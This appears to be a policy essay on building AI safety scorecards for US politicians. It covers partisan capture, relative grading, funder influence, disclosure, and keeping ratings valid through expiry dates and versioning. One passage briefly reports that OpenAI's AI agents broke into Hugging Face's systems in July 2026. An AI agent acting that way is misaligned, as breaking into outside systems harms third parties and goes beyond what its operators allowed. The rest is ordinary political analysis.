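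Voters are much less divided on AI than their representatives. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and about 10 percent of each were more excited than concerned (Blaze Media, *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*, 2026). Gallup found that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025).

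These polls show that a safety group can find supporters in both parties, but they don't show that those supporters agree on policy. One worried voter may be thinking about a child's chatbot and another about a biological weapon. Gallup's question also combined AI safety with data security, which is popular on its own.

The elections of November 3, 2026 made it more likely that a scorecard would become a party label. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, and dozens of them had run against the technology industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who treat the result as a mandate. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants protection from "AI billionaires" to be a top priority for the new majority, and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas.

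Groups on both sides had trouble electing Republicans. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally relayed by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First did better with its Democrats than with its Republicans, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report. Republicans would have done badly in close races anyway in a strong Democratic year, so these results are weak evidence about whether AI money hurt them. But safety groups still have fewer Republican allies than they spent money to elect.

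The new majority will also decide which AI bills reach the floor, and its leaders have good reason to choose bills that unite Democrats and split Republicans. In 1947, the ADA admitted that its own record made the Democratic Party look better than it was, because several issues that might have divided liberals had never come to a vote.

Safety groups need Republican support. A spokesman for Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a bill can also face a presidential veto. Republicans may also become easier to recruit. A Republican technology lobbyist told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China in AI had not resonated with voters where it needed to.

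### Items that divide each party

A scorer can reduce the overlap with party by choosing items that divide members within each party. Suppose 90 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans support each of five items. Democrats then average 4.5 out of 5 and Republicans average 1. If the scorer replaces one item with one that 60 percent of each party supports, the averages become 4.2 and 1.4, and the gap shrinks from 3.5 to 2.8.

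State authority over AI is the most promising subject for a scorecard question because it divides both parties. Republican governors and Marsha Blackburn opposed Ted Cruz over the 2025 moratorium. In Florida, the Republican governor-elect, Byron Donalds, endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million on ads for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Democrats are also divided. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who had nearly $600,000 in support from the same network, wants federal legislation to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". Federal preemption of state rules also directly concerns frontier developers, so a question about it belongs on a safety scorecard regardless of how it affects each party's average score.

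Child safety and chip exports are less suitable. Both draw support from members of both parties, as the GUARD Act and the House vote on remote access to chips showed, but that support is weak evidence of a member's views on frontier safety rules. A group that cares about these subjects should give them their own columns. Adding them to a frontier safety score to make Republicans look better would still leave the score distorted, though in a different way.

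A useful rule is to choose the items from the group's policy goals, then calculate each party's support for every item. If every item splits along party lines, the group should look for a relevant one it has missed. If there isn't one, it should publish the party-line result.

### Comparing members with their colleagues

Another remedy is to keep the same items but compare each politician with their own party. *He may be a brand new Prime Minister*, a 2026 page of updates from mySociety, describes how mySociety's website TheyWorkForYou does this for British MPs. The site groups votes into policies, such as preventing climate change, and states in a headline whether an MP voted for or against each policy. It then compares the MP with others from the same party who took part in the same votes, and notes where the MP clearly differs from them.

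Comparing MPs on the same divisions matters because parties change position. If Labour MPs split over an AI bill one year and united behind it the next, an MP who arrived in the second year would look unusually supportive of the policy next to colleagues whose records include the earlier vote.

mySociety separates "scoring" votes, which count towards the headline, from "informative" votes, which readers can see but which don't affect it. It looks for scoring votes that use Parliament's actual powers, mostly concern the policy in question, overlap little with scoring votes in other policies and matter to the public. A vote that meets only some of these criteria can appear as informative.

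An AI group could show where the parties agree by listing agreed measures as informative items, without scoring them. This would give readers a more accurate picture of the parties without making the scorecard worse at distinguishing between candidates. In its July 2026 update, mySociety left the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Alex Sobel had tried to amend with NC12, out of its published summaries because MPs had passed every major stage without a vote. It acknowledges the complaint that this approach fails to reflect cross-party agreement. LCV's exclusion of consensus votes causes the same problem.

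Party comparisons are less informative in Britain than they would be in Congress. Whips make most MPs of a party vote alike, so the comparisons mainly identify rebels. Members of Congress have more freedom to differ, and a scorecard that includes bills and letters as well as votes will pick up more of those differences.

### A Republican with two and a Democrat with four

Suppose Grant Holloway, an invented Republican, supports two of a group's five items, and Nina Brandt, an invented Democrat, supports four.

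| | Holloway | Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Items supported | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Party average | 1 | 4.5 |
| Difference from party average | +1 | −0.5 |
| Score divided by party average | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Brandt has the better record, but Holloway does better relative to his party. Both relative measures in the table can mislead. Dividing by the party average exaggerates small differences when that average is low. Eos reports that House Republicans in the bipartisan Climate Solutions Caucus averaged 16 percent on an LCV scorecard, more than three times the Republican average. They still opposed LCV on about five votes in six, and LCV's report concluded that joining the caucus was "simply not enough".

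Subtracting the party average from each candidate's score is unfair to Brandt. The maximum score is 5, so a party average of 4.5 could mean that half the Democrats scored 5 and the other half 4. "Below her party's average" would then describe half the party. It is better to print how many party colleagues scored higher, lower or the same. If 30 percent of Republicans scored 0, 45 percent scored 1, 20 percent scored 2 and 5 percent scored 3, their average would be 1, and Holloway's 2 would be higher than the scores of three quarters of them.

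### When balance misleads voters

A serious objection to grading politicians against their own party is that the grades can mislead voters. Suppose the group gives Holloway a B for doing better than most Republicans and Brandt a C for trailing some Democrats. A voter who wants audits and is choosing between the two would pick Holloway, even though Holloway supports half as many of the group's items as Brandt. If the parties differ, a scorecard that makes them look equal is wrong even if it seems fair.

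The objection is stronger in Congress than it first appears, because members also help decide which party has a majority. Holloway might vote for an audit bill himself while helping to elect leaders who never bring one to a vote. A voter who cares only about AI therefore has a good reason to consider a candidate's party as well as the candidate.

Any letter grade should therefore depend on the absolute score. The relative score can appear beside it, because the two answer questions from different readers. A voter choosing between Holloway and Brandt in November needs the absolute score. A Republican primary voter choosing between Holloway and a rival who supports nothing needs to know that 2 is high for the party, and so does a campaigner looking for the last few votes to reach 60 in the Senate. An entry could read:

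> Grant Holloway supports 2 of our 5 items. The average Republican supports 1 and the average Democrat 4.5. He scored higher than three quarters of House Republicans.

This mostly answers the objection, because a reader can't miss that Holloway supports fewer than half of the items. But his campaign can still quote the last sentence alone. His relative score can also improve without any change in his record. If the Republican average fell to 0.5, he would go from 1 above it to 1.5 above it. The group shouldn't turn relative standing into a grade, badge or award.

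Printing both scores doesn't stop capture, either. Democrats in this example still average 90 percent and Republicans 20 percent, so Republican offices may still see the group as hostile. The relative score at least credits a Republican who moves from 1 to 2, which LCV's response to the 2019 scores did not. That might keep Republican offices answering questionnaires, but this is a guess. A group could check by comparing response rates by party from one edition to the next.

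### Endorsements, advisers and party committees

Groups can also try to earn both parties' trust through the people they support and consult. In a primary, a group can back the candidate with the best record in that party, even if the other party has a better one. In a general election, it should back the candidate with the higher absolute score or stay out. Under this rule, Holloway could get an endorsement in his primary but not against Brandt. This is better than endorsing equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, which would have the same flaw as grading on a curve.

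LCV chooses its scored votes with two dozen experts from the environmental movement and related causes. Such a panel knows the subject well but may not notice how an item looks to the other party. An AI safety group could add former congressional staff from both parties and ask them, before any vote, which items their old colleagues would reject for reasons unrelated to AI. Publishing these advisers' written objections would be enough. They shouldn't have a veto, because either side could use it to remove an item that embarrassed its party.

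Public First Action is structured to be bipartisan. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it as a 501(c)(4). According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, it has ties to three PACs. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Public First PAC supports both. Leading the Future has a similar arrangement, with American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats.

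Separate committees for each party let a network speak to that party's primary voters in familiar terms. American Mission's first ad for Chris Gober in Texas called him a "Trump conservative". Donors who would never pay for the other party's ads can also give to just one committee. But voters may not realize that the two committees belong to one network, and each committee can describe the same policy differently. If the network publishes a scorecard, one group should produce a single set of grades that both committees must use.

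The 2026 results also show that a two-party structure guarantees little. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Leading the Future spent heavily on safe seats, so the figures don't measure influence. But if most of Public First's winners are Democrats, Republican offices will judge the group more by those winners than by the names of its PACs.

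### Funders as a second route to capture

A scorecard can also come to reflect its funder's interests, even if the funder gives no instructions. Staff who want next year's grant may avoid scoring a bill that the funder dislikes.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. In June 2026, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond the $20 million. That would make Anthropic's share about a quarter, but Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts it at half. Scripps may have counted later gifts, or gifts from people at Anthropic. Readers would draw very different conclusions about the group's independence from the two figures.

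A frontier developer can gain from safety rules that it already follows and its competitors don't, but it would lose from a long pause on development. A group that depends on such a company might therefore score audits and disclosure but leave out a pause. It might also leave out a pause because its staff think it unwise. An outsider couldn't tell from the scorecard which reason was decisive.

Leading the Future's funders have a more obvious interest. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan. Its other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Brockman later backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Alex Bores.

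Money and party capture can reinforce each other. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic funder of Leading the Future, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties, so it could end up with donors from only one of them. On the other side of the debate, a progressive committee funds the AI Pact, which gives Republicans who already dislike the pact's worker dividend another reason not to sign.

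Donors seem to have limited influence over politicians. Donalds supported state AI rules despite Leading the Future's ads. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" on AI. But a scorecard's staff may depend on their funder for their jobs, which neither politician did.

### What disclosure can repair

Naming donors beside the grades lets readers consider the donors' interests when judging a scorecard. It also lets journalists and rival groups check whether members who voted against a donor's wishes got worse grades than the published rules would give them. If a group hides its donors, people may assume the donors influenced the grades when the names come out.

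Disclosure works only if it is complete, and American law doesn't require it to be. A 501(c)(4) can usually keep its donors private. Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, can run issue ads without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). A group could promise to publish every gift above $10,000, including gifts that reach it through another non-profit, and to return money from anyone who insists on secrecy.

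Limits on funding do more than disclosure. Even full disclosure leaves readers to work out what the money changed, and most voters will never look at a donor list. Disclosure also can't restore the trust of a Republican office that objects to the donor. A group could refuse to take more than a tenth of its scorecard budget from any one source, although this might mean a smaller scorecard. It could also have the panel that picks the items finish before the group accepts money for that edition.

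Donor influence is hardest to detect when it affects what the group decides not to score. A list of donors won't reveal it, but it might show up if the group also publishes the bills and votes it considered and left out, with a sentence explaining each omission. If the bills that would cost a major donor the most are repeatedly left out, readers can ask whether the donor influenced the choice.

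## How can ratings stay valid as AI and its politics change?

A grade that was correct when published can later become wrong. New technology can change what a policy covers, events can raise new questions, and politicians can change their minds. These problems need different fixes. A politician who changes their mind needs a new grade, while a change in the technology may mean retiring an item for everyone.

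### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The full text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). In a June 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

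Such models soon existed. The later rows of this table use estimates from the research organization Epoch AI, in its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and its list of large models.

| Date | Models above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | None known |
| February 2025 | 1 (xAI's Grok-3) |
| Mid-2025 | 2 (Grok-3 and probably Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) |
| Start of 2027 | About 30 projected, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 |
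| Start of 2030 | More than 200 projected |

The last two rows are projections from May 2025, and the real number in late 2026 is uncertain because developers often don't publish how much computing power they used. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 used between half and twice the threshold amount.

SB 1047's cost test would have slowed this growth. If the price of computing fell by a third each year, a training run that cost $150 million in 2025 would cost $100 million in 2026 and no longer qualify. SB 53, the disclosure law that Newsom signed in 2025, kept the 10²⁶ threshold but has no cost test for models. It also counts the computing power a developer uses to refine a model after the original training, according to the California Department of Technology. The same threshold therefore covers more models under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047.

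Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the 10²⁶ threshold also appears in two newer bills, Doug Fiefia's Utah transparency bill and the federal Frontier Act. A legislator who accepted duties on a few future models in 2024 might not accept them for dozens of existing ones, so a scorer shouldn't assume that support for the threshold means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2024.

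Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover an unremarkable model and miss a more dangerous one.

One alternative is to define the frontier relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that a relative threshold would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, while the total number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would reach between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. A relative definition suits a scorecard's general principles, but a bill needs a number that a company can check before it starts training.

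California's law uses a fixed number to define which developers it covers, and the Department of Technology reviews that definition every year. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the review is meant to stop the law from gradually covering more developers than legislators intended. The department can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can adopt it. A scorecard group can change its own definition much faster, which makes it more important to tell readers when it does.

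### Questions that nobody asked in February

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, according to LaCasse. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported slowing AI development, WLRN reports. The topics that Public First Action had announced in February for its questionnaire included neither rogue agents nor the pace of development. By October, a questionnaire on frontier AI that left out these two issues would have looked badly out of date.

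Events can also change the meaning of an old question. On September 29, technology companies made a voluntary agreement at the White House to work with "independent auditors", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A candidate who told a group in February that she supported independent audits might now mean only that she supports this agreement. The group needs to ask her again, this time whether the law should require audits.

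President Trump's record shows why the wording of scorecard questions matters. On September 14, he suggested that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the voluntary agreement and called it "almost like a constitution". A scorecard that measured support for safety controls would have recorded a reversal, but his rating would have stayed the same if it measured support for binding rules.

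### Politicians who changed position

The preemption terms Lori Trahan proposed changed twice in less than six months. In June 2026, she and Jay Obernolte proposed blocking state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they introduced the Frontier Act, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

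Trahan may have changed her mind, or she may have wanted this version all along and needed Republican votes until Democrats won the House on November 3. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. A scorer doesn't need to know her motives, because the three texts and their dates show what she was proposing at each point.

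Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Axios in August 2026 that he supported a pause on building data centers in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Axios describes this as a shift from his earlier stance and also reports "stark reversals" by two Democratic governors. JB Pritzker of Illinois revoked tax breaks for data centers, and Josh Shapiro's administration in Pennsylvania criticized "irresponsible" data centers. Pritzker's change is better documented because it was an official act. All three changes concern data centers, so they don't belong in a frontier safety score.

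Ted Cruz, who championed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, is harder to classify. In September 2026 he was negotiating with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. But Reuters reports that the bill might also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Cruz may have accepted federal duties for developers in exchange for the preemption he already wanted.

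A group that rushed to give Cruz credit would have regretted it. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill the following week. By September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election.

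Some politicians add a demand without dropping an old one. After the Hugging Face attack, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and other lawmakers behind state AI safety laws called for a verified pace of development. They stressed that an agreement between companies would not replace government action, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Wiener's office. A scorer should add an item for the new demand and keep the items for their earlier demands unchanged.

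Published grades become outdated unless someone revises them. If a group had graded Trahan on her June draft and left the page undated, a voter reading it in December could not have told from the page that her proposal had changed. The Center for AI Policy last updated its campaign scorecard in September 2024, before any of these events.

### Dates, versions and expiry

A group can make its scorecard last longer by separating its principles from the evidence used to score them. A principle might be that the law should require independent experts to check the most capable AI systems before release. Under it, the group lists dated evidence, such as a vote on SB 1047 or a questionnaire answer from 2028. When a bill fails, the group keeps the principle and looks for new evidence. A principle broad enough to last for years may be too vague to score, so each one still needs a short list of what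 would satisfy it.

Each item should also have an expiry date, after which it no longer counts toward the current grade but stays visible in the record. How long an item counts is a judgment that a group could adjust.

| Evidence | When it stops counting toward the current grade |
|---|---|
| Public statement | After 12 months, or sooner if events change its meaning |
| Questionnaire answer | At the end of the two-year Congress |
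| Cosponsorship | Six months after the bill dies, unless the member signs its successor |
| Roll call or veto | After four years |

Without the six months, members who had cosponsored an audit bill would lose credit at the end of each Congress, before they could cosponsor a new one. Shorter periods keep grades current but create more work and more entries marked "insufficient evidence". Longer periods can be hard to defend in AI policy. Fiefia, arguing against a three-year block on state laws, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The model pledge above has a two-year limit for the same reason.

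Numbered versions show readers what changed between editions. The number before the point goes up when the group changes its criteria, as the AI Safety Voter Alliance will when it starts to count votes. The number after the point goes up when only the evidence changes. An invented group's log of Trahan's position on preemption could have looked like this:

| Version | Date | New evidence | Entry |
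|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June 5, 2026 | Discussion draft | Would block state AI laws for three years |
| 1.1 | July 24, 2026 | Frontier Act | Would block new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| 1.2 | November 20, 2026 | Summary of revised bill | Would let stricter state laws stand (full text not yet released) |

Old versions should stay online, with a banner at the top linking to the current one. This lets rivals quote an outdated grade, but deleting old versions would make it impossible to check whether the group had quietly improved an ally's score.

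A group also needs to publish a list of events that trigger a new round of questions. Reasonable triggers are a floor vote on frontier AI, a new federal law, and a confirmed case of an AI system breaking into outside systems. The group could then send two or three new questions within a month of the event and allow three weeks for answers. It shouldn't regrade anyone based only on a reported negotiation, as the Senate talks showed. The drawback is that a busy autumn could bring several rounds of questions, and campaigns that already ignore most questionnaires may ignore these too.

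### Should old acts count for less?

Suppose a group supported SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 813, California's 2026 law on independent verification. The table scores Newsom's decisions on these bills, along with those of two invented politicians. Each decision gets 1 if it matched the group's position and 0 if it didn't. In the last column, a decision's weight halves with each year of age, so decisions from 2024, 2025 and 2026 have weights of ¼, ½ and 1.

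| Politician | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Equal weights | Halving weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67 | 86 |
| Carla Voss, who turned against regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67 | 43 |
| Neil Tapper, who supported it only in 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33 | 57 |

Newsom's second score is (½ + 1) ÷ (¼ + ½ + 1), or 86 percent. Equal weights would give him and Voss the same score, even though he moved toward the group's position and Voss moved away from it. Halving the weights of older decisions gives them different scores and gives politicians a reason to change their minds. If a 2024 vote always keeps its full weight, a legislator who regrets it can never completely repair her score.

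But halving also rewards Tapper too generously. If a politician has one scored act in each of *n* years, the weights add up to 2 − 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is less than 2. The latest act has a weight of 1, so it always decides more than half of the score. An opportunist who opposed the group for nine years could raise their score from zero to just over 50 percent by casting one popular vote with it in the tenth year, before an election.

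Discounting also leaves less evidence. Under the earlier formula for the effective number of items, three items with these weights count as only 2.3 equally weighted ones. Halving the weight every two years would be gentler and bring Tapper down to 45 percent, but any rate of decay is hard to explain to voters.

Neither method describes Newsom well, because the three bills had different requirements. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out several provisions of SB 1047, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 813 brought back a form of outside assessment, but LaCasse points out that Newsom's 2026 laws contain no kill switch. An accurate entry would record that he supports disclosure, has moved toward outside checks, and is still undecided on shutdown powers.

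Two simple scores are better than one weighted score. A session score covers the current Congress and a career score covers everything since 2024, with every item counted equally in each. If Tapper's 2026 vote were his only item that session, he would score 100 for the session and 33 for his career, and a voter could decide which matters more. But the group should print "insufficient evidence" instead of a 100 based on one item. Session scores will often have too few items, and career scores will mix old questions with new ones.

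A rating should also show a politician's change of position on a separate line, such as "opposed audits in 2024, voted for them in 2026". The group should add this line only after an official act. It has to apply the same rule to politicians who move away from its position, or its allies will keep their good grades longer than its opponents keep their bad ones.

### A two-year calendar for two people

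Suppose a two-person 501(c)(4) tracks 60 politicians, with about five items each. If checking an item takes 15 minutes, reviewing all 300 takes 75 hours, or roughly one week with both people working full time. This calendar covers the Congress from January 2027 to January 2029.

| When | What the group does |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Archives the old edition, publishes its principles and triggers, and reads California's first report on the definition of a frontier model |
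| February–March 2027 | Sends a questionnaire to all 60 politicians and draft entries to sitting members |
| July 2027 | Reviews every item and removes expired cosponsorships |
| January 2028 | Publishes scores for the session so far, reads California's second report, and checks whether the state has designated the verification organizations that SB 813 requires |
| February 2028 | Replaces departing members with new candidates and sends a revised questionnaire |
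| July 2028 | Reviews every item again and sends draft entries for correction |
| September 2028 | Publishes the election edition and fixes its criteria until after the vote |
| November 2028 | Records which candidates won and what they promised |
| January 2029 | Publishes final session and career scores, then archives the edition |

The California reports are due every January 1, starting in 2027, with no end date, according to the State of California. Each one gives the group a reason to check whether its own definition still covers the right models.

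One person should research each entry and the other should check it against the original vote, bill or quote. They can switch halves of the list each July, so neither spends two years defending their own early judgments. The group should also keep about two weeks a year free for trigger events. If there are as many surprises in 2027 as in 2026, two weeks won't be enough, and the group should track fewer politicians rather than skip a review.

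Each entry should show when someone last checked it. If nobody has checked it for a year, the page can automatically replace the grade with "out of date" and leave the evidence in place. The group should set this up at the start, because a small organization that runs out of money may have nobody left to take down its old grades.
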